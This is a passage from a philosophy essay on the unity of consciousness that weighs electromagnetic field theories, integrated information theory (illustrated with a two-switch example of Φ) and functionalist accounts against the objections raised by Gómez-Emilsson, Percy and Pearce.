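Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think this view explains unity well but creates a *boundary problem*. The brain's field weakens quickly with distance but never reaches zero. If the field unifies Mary's experiences, we need to know why it does not also unify them with those of a protester beside her car, and why smaller regions of the field inside her head do not have experiences of their own.

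Gómez-Emilsson and Percy base their solution on the shapes that fields can take. Field lines sometimes form closed loops, and physicists have studied knotted beams of light. They suggest that the brain's field forms closed pockets, perhaps several centimetres across and a few milliseconds long, and that each pocket is one experience. Whether a pocket is closed does not depend on how an observer is moving, whereas whether two events are simultaneous does. A brain might contain billions of pockets, each with its own point of view. The point of view that a person thinks of as hers would belong to the pocket that includes activity from her immediate memory.

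The proposal is speculative, and Gómez-Emilsson and Percy outline simulations and experiments to test it. Even if the pockets exist, they would explain only where an experience ends. Explaining why everything inside a pocket is experienced together would still require the claim that fields are unified by nature, as Gómez-Emilsson and Percy acknowledge.

A field also has parts, however. Its strength differs between the left and right of Mary's brain, and in classical physics a change on one side takes time to affect the other. Light takes about a third of a nanosecond to cross 10 centimetres. In his 2015 post, Gómez-Emilsson objected to classical explanations of unity because of this kind of delay between the parts of a system. His objection applies to a classical field as much as to a network, although the delay is much shorter in a field.

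A field has no gaps, so it might appeal to someone looking for a smooth basis for Sellars's pink. But how do the field's two sides come to share one experience? The same question arises for the extended soul that Clarke refused to rule out. A field theorist can insist that the two sides are only aspects of one thing. Yet modern physics also describes the particles in neurons and computer chips as states of fields, so if being in one field were enough for unity, far too many things would be unified.

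There is better evidence that the brain's field has effects. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy cite research in which electric fields influenced the activity of neurons. *Fields or firings?* (2023) argues that applying magnetic or electric fields from outside changes consciousness, which it probably would not do if the brain's own field had no effects. But an outside field can directly make neurons fire, so we would expect this result even if only the neurons mattered. Even if the brain's field does influence neurons, that would not show that it unifies experiences.

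### Integrated information theory

According to IIT, the unity of a system lies in how its parts affect one another. The theory starts from supposedly self-evident truths about experience, called axioms, and uses them to infer what a physical system must be like to have experiences. One axiom is that every experience is unified. Tononi and Koch give the example of seeing the word HONEYMOON in the middle of a blank page, which is not just seeing HONEY on the left plus seeing MOON on the right. They infer that the physical basis of experience must also be irreducible, meaning that dividing it in any way would change what it can do as a system.

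Integrated information theory measures how integrated a system is by finding the cut that would damage it least. The loss from that cut is the system's *integrated information*, written Φ (phi). If Φ is zero, then according to the theory the system is only a collection of parts and has no experience of its own.

Two switches, A and B, can illustrate the idea. Each is either on or off and updates once a second according to a fixed rule. Suppose A is now on and B is off. We cut a connection by replacing its signal with a coin toss.

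| Rule | Next state before the cut | Next state after the least damaging cut | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each switch copies its own state | A on, B off | A on, B off | None |
| A copies its own state, B copies A | A on, B on | A on, B on | None |
| Each switch copies the other | A off, B on | One switch as before, the other a coin toss | One bit |

If switches A and B each copy only their own state, neither affects the other, so a cut between them changes nothing. If B copies A but A ignores B, blocking signals from B to A still changes nothing, because there are none. For the same reason, under integrated information theory (IIT), networks that pass signals in only one direction have no experience. When each switch copies the other, every cut makes a previously certain outcome uncertain, and only then does the pair count as one system. The full calculation of Φ, IIT's measure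 of integration, also considers past states and combinations of parts, so Φ is not simply the one bit of uncertainty that a cut adds in this example.

IIT explains some facts about the brain well. The cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet people who lose most of it do not report being less conscious. According to Tononi and Koch, this is because it consists of small modules that work largely independently. They also describe experiments in which a magnetic pulse to the cortex produces a widespread and varied response in conscious people, but a local or uniform one in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. These results support a link between consciousness and integration, but they would also fit the view that people are conscious of whatever many parts of the brain can use together.

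The inference from a unified experience to an irreducible cause is weaker. HONEYMOON has a meaning that HONEY and MOON side by side do not, but the printed letters have no effect on one another. A meaning can therefore be irreducible even when the physical thing that carries it is not. Tononi and Koch could reply that ink means something only to a reader, whereas an experience needs no reader. That makes ink a poor model of experience, but it gives no reason to think that an irreducible experience needs an irreducible cause.

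Supporters of IIT sometimes defend the axiom by arguing that an experience without unity would really be two unified experiences. This makes the axiom hard to deny, but it leaves open how many experiences a person has at once, so it does not support the unity thesis.

In 2015 Gómez-Emilsson complained that IIT assumes unity without providing a mechanism for it. He and Percy now find an answer in the version of the theory that Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) presented, which includes the principle that "what exists is what exists the most". As Percy and Gómez-Emilsson interpret this, when neurons form a conscious whole, only the whole exists. The neurons stop existing as separate things, so there is nothing left to join. On this reading, IIT implies that the conscious part of a brain is not a composite of separately existing things, even if it looks like one under a microscope. IIT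 therefore does not refute the togetherness argument's claim about composites.

Most people will find it easier to believe that the neurons still exist. If they do, Percy and Gómez-Emilsson argue, the interactions between individual units explain everything the brain does. The "whole" is then only a way of describing them, and IIT no longer explains unity.

They also raise a problem about change over time. The set of neurons with the highest Φ can shift when the pattern of firing changes, even if the wiring stays the same. If it shifts to a region that neither overlaps nor touches the old one, either the person stays behind and is no longer the largest consciousness in her brain, or she jumps to the new region without crossing the space between. Supporters could deny that a self lasts from one moment to the next. The problem would also be much less pressing if such jumps turned out never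 to happen in healthy brains.

Other consequences of IIT are hard to believe even when only a single moment is considered. Two switches that copy each other could have a minimal experience. A silent neuron contributes to a person's experience if it could fire, but not if a drug has disabled it, although it is silent in both cases. Tononi and Koch also hold that a digital computer would experience next to nothing even while faithfully simulating a human brain, because under IIT experience depends on the causal structure of the machine itself, not that of the brain it simulates.

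### Unity as the joint use of information

Functionalists think a state is conscious because of what it does, such as guiding speech, reasoning and action. They can explain unity the same way, by saying that Mary's experiences of the song and the crowd are unified because she can use both at once. This ability follows from how her neurons are connected, so it needs neither strong emergence nor a physically undivided state.

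Some functionalist theories don't explain the unity of consciousness. Bayne points out that on Fred Dretske's account, a sight and a feeling could each be conscious because each guides behaviour separately, but nothing ensures that they form one experience. Sydney Shoemaker avoids this problem by holding that what makes a state conscious is closely connected to what makes it conscious together with other states.

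Bayne also gives functionalists a reason to reject Pearce's starting point. Pearce imagines separate pixels and asks what could combine them. Bayne thinks that a person's experiences arise as parts of a whole, as the organs of a body do, so nothing has to join them afterwards. If the brain had a special mechanism for joining them, it should sometimes fail and leave a patient with scattered fragments of experience, but he knows of no such disorder. Even if split-brain patients have two streams of consciousness, he compares this to splitting a coconut with an axe rather than separating an orange into segments that were already there.

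This is a reasonable argument against the idea that each sense first produces its own separate experience. It is weaker against Pearce, because a neuron with a pixel of experience could not tell anyone about it. Bayne also says he is not trying to explain how neural activity gives rise to experience, so Pearce can still ask why the activity of many cells should produce one whole experience.

The functionalist's weakest point is the step from using two things together to experiencing them together. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson note that a system can combine information through a series of separate operations. A computer might process the song, store the result, process the crowd, and then use both results to adjust the radio's volume. Functionalists can reply, with Dennett, that a person can experience events as simultaneous even if the brain processes them at different times. But that explains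 how a system could represent two things as simultaneous, which is not obviously the same as experiencing both.

Functionalists must also specify which kind of joint use matters. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson point out that molecules, cells and whole brain regions all process information at once, and that much of this processing is unconscious even though it affects experience. A functionalist might find a precise kind of joint use that always accompanies unified experience and claim that the two are identical. Sperling's experiment challenges this claim, unless his viewers had the whole grid of letters available for an instant or were wrong to think they saw every letter.

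In a 2015 post, Gómez-Emilsson suggests an experiment that might show whether passing signals between the hemispheres is enough for unity. Surgeons would replace a patient's corpus callosum with artificial neurons that do the same job. If her experiences were no longer unified, the signals would not be enough. But if the artificial neurons passed on all the same signals, she would still read TAXABLE as one word and say that she saw all of it. A functionalist would conclude that her experiences were still unified. Pearce could disagree, and nothing the patient said or did would show which of them was right.
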